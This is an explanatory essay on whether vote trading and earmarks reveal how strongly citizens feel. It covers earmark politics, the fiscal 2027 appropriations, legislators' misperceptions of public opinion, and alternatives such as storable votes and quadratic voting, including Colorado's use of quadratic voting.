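The ranking alone can't show whether earmarks reflect how much people care or how much power their representative has. The coast near New Orleans does need protection from hurricanes, but its representative is also the majority leader. Changes in power provide better evidence. Cohen, Malloy and Joshua Coval reported in 2011 that a state's earmarks rise by about 40 to 50 percent when one of its senators becomes chair of one of the most powerful committees. A senator usually gets such a post because a more senior colleague has left or the senator's party has won a majority, so the state's needs are unlikely to have changed at the same time.

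Ordinary committee seats seem to be worth much less. Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler used decades of federal spending data to follow members of Congress as they gained and lost seats, and reported in 2016 that seats on key committees brought little extra money. Only the chairs of Appropriations subcommittees brought home more, and only from programs that their own subcommittees controlled. Womack fits this pattern, with 94 percent of his earmarks in the bill he oversees. Earmarks are a small part of the spending Berry and Fowler counted, so a seat could matter more for earmarks than their results suggest.

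Published requests help separate demand from power. Ken Calvert and Young Kim, two California Republicans, ran against each other in November 2026 after redistricting put them in the same district. Calvert, who chairs the Defense subcommittee, secured $74.8 million, about 80 percent of what he had requested. Kim secured $26.1 million, or 46 percent. These figures imply requests of about $94 million and $57 million, so Calvert asked for 1.6 times as much as Kim and got 2.9 times as much. An optimizer would do better to use the requests than the awards, though even the requests may reflect power, since a senior member who expects to succeed has more reason to ask for more.

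Party leaders also have reason to give earmarks to members in close races. David Valadao, a Republican in a close race, ranked 21st with $47 million. Thomas Kean Jr., another vulnerable Republican, secured $16.5 million for 18 projects, although he hadn't voted at the Capitol since March 5. Leaders can hardly have been rewarding his votes on current bills, but they had reason to want his party to keep the seat. So a town in a marginal district may get a new fire station sooner than an equally needy town in a safe district.

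Earmarks also leave out most of the federal money a district receives. Lee argues in *Different Constituencies, Different Priorities* that House members need earmarks more than senators do, because senators can take credit for the large grants that go to whole states by formula, while a House member has trouble claiming any part of them. A senator who requests few projects may therefore have an easier way to please voters.

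### What the ban and the return changed

Many former leaders blamed the ban for gridlock. LegBranch's *Exit Earmarks, Enter Letter-marks* quotes Trent Lott, once the Senate's Republican leader, complaining that leaders now had "no sticks and very few carrots". The number of laws enacted doesn't clearly support this. Congress enacted about 280 laws in 2011 and 2012, just after the ban began, but about 440 in 2017 and 2018, with the ban still in force. It enacted about 365 in 2021 and 2022, when earmarks returned, and about 275 in the next two years. The number of bills the Senate passes has also fallen by more than half since 1970, and much of that decline came before the ban. Raw counts are a poor measure, though, since one huge spending bill counts the same as a bill to rename a post office.

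The CMC Policy Lab's *Congressional Earmarking Reform* examined roll-call votes on bills that leaders had made a priority. In a regression, the probability that a member supported such a bill was about 10 percent lower after the earmark ban. Before the ban, members who received earmarks were only slightly more likely to support these bills than members who didn't, so it is hard to blame the ban for the whole decline, unless the hope of a future project had kept other members loyal. The ban also began just as the Tea Party movement brought many new Republicans to Congress who disliked spending and compromise. Comparing the years before and after the ban can't separate the effect of their arrival from that of losing earmarks.

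*Pork-Barrel Politics and Polarization* (2019) proposes a slower effect that works through elections. If voters care about local projects as well as ideology, candidates have a reason to compete to bring home more money, and voters may accept a moderate who is good at it. Without earmarks, ideology counts for more. The article finds support for this in data from after 2011, but polarization was rising long before then, and nobody knows what those Congresses would have looked like with earmarks.

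The return of earmarks in 2021 gave leaders a chance to win votes across party lines again. About a third of the House members who requested them that year were Republicans, and the share is now above 45 percent. Yet only nine House Republicans voted for the fiscal 2023 spending bill, which had 7,234 earmarks, and many others voted against money for their own districts. Eighteen Republican senators supported the bill, but spending bills often won votes from both parties in the Senate during the earmark ban too. The fiscal 2027 House bill for transportation and housing contains 3,014 earmarks worth $3.6 billion, yet it passed committee by only 34 votes to 27, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations Watch* (2026).

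Rostenkowski gave his opponents nothing, but House members can now often vote no and keep their projects. LegBranch's *Congressional Earmarks* (2016) describes a proposal to take projects away from members who voted against the spending bills. Mark Schmitt of New America, a think tank, doubted that earmarks would make much difference to Republicans who had no interest in that kind of deal. The votes since 2021 suggest he was largely right about the House. But if leaders don't make projects conditional on votes, the projects may be somewhat better evidence of what members want for their districts, since leaders aren't saving them for undecided members.

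The clearest effect of the ban was that federal agencies, rather than members of Congress, chose which projects to fund. Members wrote to the agencies to ask for money for their districts. This practice, called letter-marking, is less transparent than earmarking, according to Good Authority's *This is what will make it harder for Congress*. A member could denounce federal spending in public and ask for a share of it by letter. The bargaining continued, but an analyst who looked only at bills would have thought it had stopped.

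The return of earmarks gave Congress back only a little of this control, because the caps limit them to 1 percent of discretionary spending or less. But earmarks may now be more valuable to members. According to a news summary by fedbudgetguy in *Congressionally Directed Spending (Earmarks) Explained*, the White House was putting political appointees in charge of approving federal grants in June 2026, and its budget director, Russell Vought, said the new rules would protect earmarks. A member who fears that appointees will reject her district's grant application has a new reason to seek an earmark, even if the project is no more urgent than before.

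### Where the fiscal 2027 bills stand

Congress has not yet funded any of the 6,694 House projects. The House committee moved quickly in the spring, but the Senate's subcommittees had not taken up any bills by June 30, according to the American Action Forum's *A FY 2027 Appropriations Progress Report*. On September 1, the House passed a stopgap funding bill to keep agencies open through December 11, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its last five bills on November 16.

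At the end of November, Congress had not completed any of the twelve annual spending bills. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another stopgap was the most likely next step. The White House wanted it to last until March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. A stopgap generally continues existing programs at existing levels, so new local projects have to wait for the full-year bills. In March 2025, Congress gave up on that year's bills and funded the rest of the year with an extension that contained no earmarks. If it does so again, the projects in the House bills will get nothing, regardless of how much their districts need them.

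## Whether lawmakers' deals speak for citizens

In the council examples, each member knew what her district wanted and voted accordingly. Real lawmakers have to work this out from elections, letters, donations and protests, and they may act for reasons of their own. A deal is evidence of what citizens want only if citizens reveal how strongly they feel and lawmakers notice this and act on it when they bargain.

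Errors compound at each step between what districts feel and what lawmakers bargain for. Suppose the correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, is 0.7 between how strongly districts feel and what they reveal, between what they reveal and what lawmakers perceive, and between what lawmakers perceive and what they bargain for. If the errors at each step are unrelated, the correlation between the districts' feelings and the bargaining is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Real correlations vary a lot by issue. In a 1963 article, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes compared district opinion with what members of Congress thought it was, and found a correlation of about 0.6 on civil rights but below 0.2 on social welfare. They interviewed so few people in each district that some of the mismatch was probably chance.

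### What citizens reveal

A vote for a candidate covers many issues at once, so it usually reveals little about the voter's view on any one of them, unless the voter would switch candidates over that issue. A congressman told the political scientist Richard Fenno, "There isn't one voter in 20,000 who knows my voting record", except on the one thing that affects him. Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) found that some groups of voters do have settled views on a topic they care deeply about, but that these groups are smaller than researchers had presumed.

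Letters, donations and protests take time or money, so the people who do these things probably care about the issue. In *Frustrated Majorities* (2022), Seth Hill builds on this idea to argue that candidates sometimes side with an intense minority simply to win votes. Voters who care intensely about an issue are more likely to choose a candidate based on it than lukewarm voters, who will probably choose on other grounds.

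Hill sets out the mathematics in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (2022). Suppose Ann and Alex want a proposal to pass and Bob wants it to fail. Getting their way is worth 6 to an intense voter and 1 to a lukewarm one, and each voter has a one-in-four chance of being intense. Two candidates know which side each voter is on but not who is intense. Before the candidates choose their positions, each voter can do something that takes time or money, such as attending a rally. The candidates will side with Bob only if he cares at least as much as Ann and Alex combined, which means he must be intense and both of them lukewarm.

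In one equilibrium, every intense voter takes an action that lowers their utility by 0.5625, and every lukewarm voter stays at home. If a lukewarm Bob pretended to be intense, he would gain 1 only if Ann and Alex were both lukewarm, which has a probability of 0.75², or 0.5625. His expected gain would only equal the utility he lost by acting. An intense Bob expects to gain 6 × 0.5625, or about 3.4, for the same loss. The candidates can therefore treat the action as evidence of intensity.

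To see whether this raises total welfare, let b be what the outcome is worth to an intense voter and q the chance that a voter is intense. Bob gets his way with probability q(1 − q)², which raises total welfare by b − 2 each time. The three voters together spend an average of 3q(1 − q)² on their actions. If q is less than one half, the net change is

q(1 − q)²(b − 2) − 3q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q)²(b − 5).

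Total welfare therefore rises only if intense voters care more than five times as much as lukewarm ones. Ann and Alex are worse off on average either way, because they sometimes lose and sometimes pay to avoid losing.

Hill applies the theory to two American cases in *Politicians Side with Intense Minorities*, a chapter of the book. Majorities supported federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in the early 2000s, but policy stayed restrictive for most of the decade. Large majorities supported new gun regulations after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, but Congress passed none. Hill concludes that an intense minority appears to have shown how strongly it opposed the regulations through political action that took time, effort or money.

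Goidel, Davis and Gaddie (2023), in a review of *Frustrated Majorities*, ask what we should conclude about people who lack the resources to signal how much they care. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use donations as evidence of how strongly people feel. If a dollar matters ten times as much to a poor voter as to a rich one, the poor voter has to care ten times as much about an issue before a $500 donation is worthwhile. A lawmaker who sees only the donations will mistake wealth for strong feeling. It would help to know how great a sacrifice an action is for each person. LaGina Gause has argued that protest by people with few resources should impress lawmakers more because it requires a greater sacrifice.

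### Why a million consumers stay silent

Each of Hill's three voters has a good chance of affecting the result, but a single voter in a large electorate does not. Mancur Olson explained the consequences in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a sugar tariff would bring ten growers $300,000 each and cost a million consumers $5 each. A lobbying campaign costs $100,000 and makes the tariff 50 percentage points more likely to pass. Any one grower would pay for the whole campaign, because it is worth $150,000 to him on average.

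If each consumer gave ten cents, they could fund an equally good campaign against the tariff. But giving ten cents is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of saving $5 by at least two percentage points, and one contribution in a million won't do that. Each consumer also benefits from the campaign whether or not she gives. So only the growers lobby, and the tariff passes even though it lowers total welfare by $2 million.

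The growers' lobbying shows that each of them cares far more than any consumer does, but not which group has more at stake overall. If the tariff cost each consumer $1 instead of $5, consumers would be just as silent, but the tariff would raise total welfare by $2 million. An AI policy optimizer that treated silence as indifference would recommend the tariff in both cases.

Well-organized sugar producers give their district's member a reason to trade votes for the tariff, while hardly any member hears from enough consumers to demand something in return. Consumers then bear the externality of the trade, as East did.

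Olson knew that some large groups do organize, and he explained many of them by the other benefits they offer. For example, farmers could join a farm organization for its insurance, so its membership might be a poor measure of how strongly farmers felt about policy. Civil rights and environmental campaigns are harder for him to explain, because many people joined them out of conviction, with little to gain personally. His theory predicts who will have an advantage better than it predicts who will act.

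Hill acknowledges that voters in a large electorate have reason to leave the burden of acting to others. His model can still work if candidates treat a whole group as having only weak preferences whenever any member fails to act. Every member's action would then matter, but no lawmaker could apply that rule to a million sugar consumers.

### What lawmakers get wrong

Even when citizens speak up, lawmakers may misjudge them. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, collected 3,765 survey responses from American politicians in 2012 and 2014. They asked state legislators and candidates what percentage of people in their districts would agree with various policies, and compared the answers with a large national survey. The results for 2014 were:

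| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Abortion always legal as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% |
| Police questioning of anyone they suspect is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |
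| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% |

Every error overstated how conservative the public was. Broockman and Skovron suggest that this is because lawmakers hear disproportionately from conservatives. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to report having contacted their House member's office. This can't be the whole explanation. In Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, conservatives were mostly no more likely than liberals to contact politicians, yet about four in five politicians interviewed there also overestimated how conservative the public was.

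The way surveys ask politicians about their constituents may also exaggerate politicians' errors. In 2024, nearly 800 Canadian local politicians estimated where their average constituent stood on a left-right scale. They also placed 20 tokens along the same scale to show how their constituents' views were distributed. Averaging the tokens cut their overestimate of conservatism in half. Politicians may understand the groups in their districts better than they can summarize them in one number.

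Members of Congress rely heavily on their staff, who seem to make similar mistakes. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed 101 chiefs of staff and legislative directors in August 2016 for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*. More than 80 percent rated constituents' opinions or messages as very or extremely important to their advice. Yet 91 percent underestimated support for background checks in their district or state, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Staff whose bosses faced closer elections were generally no more accurate.

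For someone studying bargains, the pattern of the errors matters more than their average size. If every lawmaker underestimated support by 20 points, an analyst could still tell which districts supported a policy most. Broockman and Skovron found something close to this, with estimates rising strongly where support was higher. But when Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues looked at each party separately on five issues, staff estimates tracked local opinion to a statistically significant degree in only two of the ten cases. Their sample was small, with a response rate under 10 percent, so they could have missed weaker relationships. If they are right, though, no simple correction to the estimates will recover what constituents think.

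The errors also complicate Hill's account of gun regulation, because his model assumes that politicians know when they are opposing a majority. Many politicians may have thought the public was evenly divided on background checks. Calls and letters from opponents could have persuaded them that opponents felt strongly and also led them to overestimate how many there were. Hill points out in his reply to reviewers that candidates would sometimes side with an intense minority even if they knew everyone's position and intensity. That is true in the model, but it doesn't show that intensity explains what Congress did.

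In *A Theory of Political Parties* (2012), Bawn and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that voters have an "electoral blind spot", where they can't reliably tell what politicians are doing. Organized groups use it to push their own agendas through the parties, giving up as little policy to voters as possible. This explanation fits a tax break for a parking garage better than it fits a gun bill that was on the news every night.

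Most of these surveys ask which side people are on. A member who trades votes also has to know which issue her constituents care about more. In *How well do politicians understand what matters to voters?*, Butler reports a survey of more than 850 politicians in four countries that tested something close to this. The measure of an issue's importance was how many people expressed an opinion on it instead of answering "don't know". When shown two issues, politicians picked the more important one over two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing.

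That is fairly good for an individual but less good for a trade, which depends on two people's judgment. If each trader is right two-thirds of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in only four trades out of nine. Real traders may do better, since they are more likely to trade when one issue obviously matters more. But having an opinion is also a weak measure of how much people care, because nearly everyone may have an opinion on an issue that matters much to only a few.

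Butler also found that politicians tended to underestimate an issue's importance when they cared less about it themselves or knew that voters disagreed with them. Many of the Liberal Democrats involved in their party's 2010 decision to break its promise on British tuition fees believed that voters would eventually judge them on other things, such as the economy. A lawmaker who thinks this way may trade away the issues on which her constituents most want her to hold firm. She may also know less about their opinions on those issues. In the same four countries, Butler and Walgrave found that politicians judged public opinion more accurately on issues they thought mattered to voters, but not necessarily on issues that actually mattered to voters.

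### Donors, organized groups and everyone else

In a survey by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, lawmakers' staff said they log calls, emails and letters by issue and position, and often use the totals when advising on how to vote. But in an experiment within the survey, staff were more likely to think a letter represented constituents' views if it came from a business than if it came from ordinary constituents.

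In another experiment, staff counted how many statements on a list applied to them, so that nobody had to admit to any particular one. Some staff saw an extra statement about having changed their mind on legislation after a group gave their boss a campaign contribution. The difference between the average counts for the two lists implied that about 45 percent had done so. With only about 50 people seeing each list, the true figure could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

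In a field experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get more access to officials. A political organization asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were at least three times as likely to attend when the request described the visitors as donors rather than as constituents. The visitors wanted to discuss the same bill in both cases, so anyone who took a senior official's attendance as a sign of strong local concern would often have been wrong.

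In the best-known study of policy outcomes, published in 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what happened to 1,779 policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 with their support among middle-income and affluent Americans and with the positions of major interest groups. When a fifth of affluent people supported a change, the government adopted it about 18 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent when four-fifths did. After Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and the interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no separate effect.

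Critics such as Peter Enns and Robert Erikson doubted that average citizens have so little influence. Middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose views matter. In a 2017 reanalysis, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two groups were on opposite sides of only 185 proposals, and that the affluent got their way on 53 percent of them, a much smaller advantage than the original result suggests. But none of these figures covers issues that pollsters never asked about, and pollsters rarely ask about a tax break for one industry. The figures also measure how many people favor a proposal but not how strongly they feel about it, so they can't show whether the affluent win because they care more.

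Better information can bring lawmakers closer to their constituents' views. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls or a single poll changed how legislators voted. In one, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave some New Mexico legislators poll results from their own districts, and those legislators then voted more in line with local opinion. But information doesn't always help. In *Elites Misperceive the Public*, Grossmann reports Adam Thal's finding that politicians overestimated their constituents' financial struggles and that correcting this mistake didn't change the politicians' opinions.

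### Does a bargain reveal the public's will or create it?

Probably few citizens wanted crop subsidies and food stamps together before farm and city lawmakers agreed to support each other's programs. If we treat the bargain as evidence of what each group already wanted, a good enough survey could replace it. Or we could think that the agreement helped make the package the public's choice, a role that even a perfect survey would leave out.

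Arthur Bentley, an early pluralist, argued in *The Process of Government* (1908) that politics consists of groups pressing against one another, and that no public will exists apart from them. On this view, a bargain can't show what the public as a whole wanted beforehand. It can show what the groups wanted, but Bentley recognized that a group's influence depends on its numbers and technique as well as the intensity of its interest. Dahl thought that in normal American politics any active and legitimate group could make itself heard at some crucial stage. If so, people who lose a bargain have at least had a chance to shape it, which gives the result some claim to their consent.

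Olson's sugar consumers never become active, so they get no such chance. E. E. Schattschneider complained in 1960 that in the pluralist heaven "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent", and Dahl himself later worried much more about unequal resources. Consent can achieve some of what the pluralists want, but only for the people who give it, so North and South can make the library and the pool their own joint decision but can't consent for East.

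Deliberative democrats want decisions to rest on reasons that citizens can offer one another. Gutmann and Thompson (2004), in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, write that it isn't enough for citizens to assert their power through voting or interest-group bargaining, and that nobody seriously proposed settling the decision to go to war by logrolling. If a senator voted for a war in exchange for a dam, the trade would be good evidence that her constituents needed the dam. She would still do wrong, because even a desperate need for a dam doesn't justify a war.

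Their view is less convincing for libraries and swimming pools, where people may want different things. Jane Mansbridge argues in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* that some conflicts of interest can't become part of a larger common good without distortion. In *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy*, Mansbridge, Bohman and colleagues (2010) therefore allow people to argue from self-interest, as long as fairness limits what they ask for and they aim to avoid coercion, which nobody can eliminate completely. They also count some negotiation as deliberation, including integrative negotiation, in which people look for a solution that serves both sides.

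For example, North and South might discover while negotiating that one building could hold both the library and the pool for less money. Neither district wanted a shared building beforehand, so a survey would have missed it. The bargain partly created that preference, and both sides could explain why they accepted it. If South instead got North's vote by threatening to block road repairs in North's district, the roll call could look the same, but North's agreement would mainly show that she feared losing the repairs.

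Robert Goodin argued in *Laundering Preferences* (1986) that a society should filter out some wants before adding up the rest. Suppose South's residents dislike East's so much that their member will support North's library only if the council bars East's residents from the pool. The trade shows accurately how strongly they feel, but Goodin would not count their wish, even if North agreed to the deal. He thought that public debate does some of this filtering, because people are reluctant to defend spiteful demands in the open. Vote trading can get around the filter, since South's member can trade his vote without defending his demand in public. Filtering would also give a great deal of power to whoever decides which wants to exclude. Few people would object to excluding spite, but they would disagree about religious or moral convictions.

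Edmund Burke thought a representative should act as a trustee, using his own judgment rather than simply passing on what voters want. In 1774 he told the voters of Bristol that he owed them "not his industry only, but his judgment", and that Parliament was "not a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests". A trustee's deals are evidence of what he thinks is good for people, which may be very different from what they want. In 1778 Burke supported freer trade with Ireland, which many Bristol merchants strongly opposed, so inferring their views from his would have given the wrong answer.

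Burke gave up the seat in 1780, when he saw that he would lose. Bristol's voters could refuse their consent because they knew what he had done. Ross (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy's Information Problem* that most Americans lack the time and information to judge their representatives in this way, and that officials win re-election at historically high rates despite ignoring what most people want. If Ross is right, a lawmaker's re-election is poor evidence that her constituents accept the bargains she made for them.

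## Ways to measure intensity without deals between lawmakers

If analysts could measure directly how strongly citizens feel about an issue, they would have less need to infer it from lawmakers' deals. The easiest way is to ask people how much they care, but anyone who expects the answer to affect a decision has reason to exaggerate. Economists have therefore designed ballots on which people must give something up to express a strong preference. Vote trading requires the same kind of sacrifice, but people can use these ballots without finding a trading partner.

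### Saving votes for later

Casella (2005), in *Storable votes*, proposed letting committee members save their votes. Each member gets one new vote at every meeting, so a member who abstains at the first has two at the second. Casella had the European Union in mind, where a country may need more say when a decision threatens one of its fundamental interests.

Suppose a council has two members, North and South, and will meet twice. Each is equally likely to favor or oppose a proposal, and their intensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the votes are tied, the council follows the preferences of any members who cast no votes, and tosses a coin if that doesn't settle it. An extra vote then raises North's chance of getting her way by 25 percentage points at either meeting, whatever South does. She should therefore vote at the first meeting if she cares about that proposal more than she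 expects to care about the next one, which means an intensity above 0.5. If she saves the vote, an observer can infer that her intensity is below 0.5.

Compared with ordinary voting, this raises each member's expected gain over a coin toss by an eighth. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 brings some gain, so members needn't find the best one.

With two members and two meetings, trading a vote today for a vote tomorrow works as well as storable votes, which let members save votes for later decisions. With three members, a trade gives the buyer control of the first decision and the seller control of the second, and the third member has no say in either. If a member saves her votes, both of her colleagues gain influence today. Casella found that storable votes did better than trading in every case she tried. But her formulas imply that three members with evenly spread intensities and only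 two decisions do about 3 percent worse with storable votes than with ordinary voting, and 12.5 percent worse with trading. She expected storable votes to bring gains in larger committees, over longer periods, or when preferences are less polarized.

People don't seem to need to follow the theory exactly to use storable votes well. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that participants departed from the equilibrium strategies but still cast more votes when they cared more. The resulting welfare was very close to what the theory predicted.

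In a large electorate, each voter would usually do best to put all her movable votes on one proposal. Casella and Andrew Gelman therefore suggested a simpler ballot, with one ordinary vote on each proposal and a single bonus vote to add to any of them. With four proposals and evenly spread intensities, the expected gain over a coin toss is 12 percent larger than under majority voting. This result assumes that supporters and opponents are equally intense on average and that neither side has a predictable majority.

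Storable votes can also help a permanent minority. North and South didn't need East's vote after they made their deal, but with three votes to distribute as she liked, she could defeat one of their projects if they cast only one vote each for it. She might do this even if she cared equally about every project. In a 2017 model that Casella and Macé describe, everyone cares equally about every issue, and storable votes still let a permanent minority win occasionally. Concentrated votes therefore don't prove strong feeling, because they are sometimes tactical.

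### Why a quadratic price reveals intensity

In *Voting Squared* (2015), Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic voting for democratic politics. In the version with money, voters buy votes from the election organizer, and the total price rises with the square of the number they buy. If one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The organizer then returns the money, giving each voter the average of what the others paid.

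Suppose getting her way is worth x to a voter, and she thinks each vote she buys raises her chance of getting it by p. If v votes cost kv², she chooses the v that maximizes

pvx − kv².

A little more of v brings her px per vote and costs 2kv per vote. She therefore keeps buying until px = 2kv, which gives

v = (p/2k)x.

If p and k are the same for everyone, a voter who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes, and the side with more at stake in total wins. Other pricing rules don't have this effect. At a flat price of k per vote, she would buy no votes if px were below k and as many as she could if px were above k, much as in the market for votes. If the total price rose with the cube of v, her votes would increase only with the square root of her intensity.

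In the first town in the bus-line example, sixty non-riders would each gain $10 from closing the line and forty riders would each lose $100. Suppose k is $1 and everyone thinks each vote raises their side's chance of winning by two percentage points. Each rider then buys one vote for $1, and each non-rider buys a tenth of a vote for one cent. The riders win by 40 votes to 6, and the line stays open. In the second town, where riders would lose only $5 each, they each buy a twentieth of a vote and lose by 6 votes to 2. Majority voting closed the line in both towns, but quadratic voting closes it only in the second, where the total gains from closing it exceed the total losses.

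This depends on everyone believing that each vote has the same influence. If riders in the second town thought a vote was four times as influential as non-riders thought it was, they would buy 8 votes and win, despite having less at stake. If everyone knew that the first town's result would be 40 to 6, nobody would have reason to buy a vote. The theory assumes that voters know only the general distribution of preferences. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang showed that, in a large electorate whose preferences follow a bell curve, voters can buy votes in proportion to the intensity of their preferences because each extra vote has nearly constant influence. Steven Lalley and Weyl extended this finding to other distributions. Some voters with extreme preferences then don't buy in proportion to intensity, but they are too few to undo the finding in a large electorate.

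Voters' wealth must not matter either. When wealth is unequal, the ballot measures willingness to pay, so a rider for whom a dollar matters ten times as much as it does for another, equally concerned rider buys a tenth as many votes. Casella and Macé think that building this link between wealth and political influence into an institution provokes "justified repugnance".

The third assumption is that voters don't collude. A rider who buys two votes herself pays $4. If she buys one and gives $1 to a friend who wasn't going to vote so he can buy the other for her, she pays only $2. The organizer also has to set k. If k is too high, people buy so few votes that habit or a wish to express themselves may influence them more than the outcome. If it is too low, some people will spend large sums.

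Goeree and Zhang tested quadratic voting in the laboratory and found significant welfare gains over majority voting, mostly for participants with moderate preferences. These participants bought more votes than the theory predicted, and those with strong preferences bought fewer, so an analyst who relied on the purchases alone would underestimate how much the two groups differed in intensity. After trying both methods, 90 percent of groups chose quadratic voting over majority rule.

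### Equal credits instead of money

Organizers can take wealth out of quadratic voting by giving everyone the same number of artificial credits to spend across several issues. Suppose Ann and Alex each have 100 credits, and v votes on an issue cost v² credits. If each vote on any issue has the same perceived influence, the best number of votes on issue j is

v<sub>j</sub> = 10x<sub>j</sub> / √(x₁² + x₂² + …).

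| | Intensity on issue 1 | Intensity on issue 2 | Votes on issue 1 | Votes on issue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Alex | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

The ballots show that each of them cares a third more about issue 1 than about issue 2, whereas a vote trade would have shown only which issue mattered more. But their ballots are identical even though Ann has twice as much at stake on both issues, so if they disagree about issue 1, their votes cancel out. Equal credits therefore don't provide the common unit that Arrow found missing. Credits maximize total welfare only if the square root in the formula is about the same for everyone, or if society decides to treat it as the same.

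The result also depends on what else is on the ballot. Suppose the organizer adds a third issue that Ann values at 24 and Alex at 0. Ann now puts about 9 votes on the new issue and only 3 on issue 1, where Alex still casts 8. An organizer could add the third issue to help Alex win. Casella had the same worry about storable votes, but in two models she studied later, the agenda setter benefited without causing the others substantial losses.

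Voters can also use credits to logroll. Casella and Macé imagine two voters who want the same outcome on two issues but have different priorities. The first plans to spend 4 credits on issue 1, which buys 2 votes, and nothing on issue 2. The second plans the reverse. If each instead spends 1 credit on each issue, each issue still gets 2 votes, but both voters save 2 credits to use elsewhere. An analyst reading their ballots would conclude that each voter cared equally about both issues, when each cared about only one.

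Suppose a planner knows that everyone feels strongly about three issues in ten, and gives each person a budget of exactly three issues to mark as important. A person who marks an issue she hardly cares about has to leave out one of her real priorities. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 2007 that, as the number of decisions linked by such a budget grows without limit, people can report truthfully and the outcome becomes fully efficient.

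But the planner must know how intensities are distributed, and each person's intensity on one issue must be independent of her intensity on others. A farmer who cares about one farm bill, for example, will probably care about the next. Someone who feels strongly about seven issues in ten would have to misreport four of them.

### Testing the ballots in California

Casella and Sanchez tried both kinds of ballot on the Californians who had divided 100 points among four propositions. In the first sample, each of the 306 people had one ordinary vote on every proposition, plus a single bonus vote. In the second, each of the 313 people chose among four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 and one of weight 2. These weights are close to those a person would get under quadratic voting by dividing four credits equally among the votes.

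Neither method changed the result on any proposition, even where a change would have raised welfare. In the first sample, supporters of immigration checks were a narrow minority but gave the proposition more points in total than opponents did. Yet opponents cast 52 bonus votes on it and supporters only 45. Casella and Sanchez say this may have been chance. Overall, 74 percent of people put the bonus vote on the proposition they had given the most points.

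Since a single election shows little about a voting method, Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 more from each sample by drawing respondents at random. They scored the results so that a coin toss counted as 0 percent and a win for the side with more points on every proposition counted as 100 percent. These are averages over four assumptions about how people would vote:

| | Bonus-vote sample | Quadratic sample |
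|---|---|---|
| Elections in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Welfare score under majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Welfare score under the new method | 85% | 98% |
| Elections with a minority win in which welfare fell | 11% | 31% |

On average, both methods produced higher welfare than majority voting, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In simulations using the votes people actually cast, welfare fell in 28 percent of the elections with a minority win in the bonus-vote sample and 36 percent in the quadratic sample. People also concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic sample, 40 percent chose the single heavy vote, but according to the theory, only 24 percent should have.

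The welfare scores come from the 100 points, and everyone had the same number. The test therefore couldn't show whether either method helps when some people have more at stake on all four propositions.

### Colorado's experiment with credits

Democrats in the Colorado House adopted quadratic voting in 2019 to decide which bills to fund. More than 100 bills would have cost over $120 million, but budget writers had set aside about $40 million. The Colorado Sun reported that each House Democrat had cast one vote for each of 15 bills the year before, which left what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. Under the new system each Democrat had 100 credits, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block 'quadratic voting' by legislative Democrats* (2023). A member could use all 100 to cast ten votes for one bill or five votes for each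 of four bills.

A bill on the gender pay gap won the most votes, and Hansen said the vote gave leaders "a better signal with less noise". But two of the session's most important proposals, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, got few votes. Hansen thought his colleagues had sensibly saved their credits because they knew leaders would fund these proposals anyway. In the formula, p was close to zero, so v was small however large x was. An analyst who used only the credits would have concluded that Democrats hardly cared about either proposal.

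It is unclear how much the method changed which bills got funded. Leaders funded some low-ranked bills they considered too important to drop, and Hansen expected that many of the winners would have got money under any system. Senate Democrats ranked their favorite bills that year. Rachel Zenzinger, Hansen's appropriations committee counterpart in the state senate, thought ranking was simpler and produced a similar outcome. The method also measured lawmakers' priorities, which may differ from their constituents'.

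Both Senate caucuses and several state agencies later tried quadratic voting, according to RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*. RadicalxChange, the nonprofit that supplied the software, reported only the totals to lawmakers and destroyed the individual ballots. The Denver District Court held in its *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024) that this secrecy broke the state's open meetings law. The judge called quadratic voting lawful and useful in itself but barred lawmakers from using it "without full transparency", according to Roberts's *Lawmakers' use of anonymous 'quadratic voting' system violates Colorado's open meetings law*.

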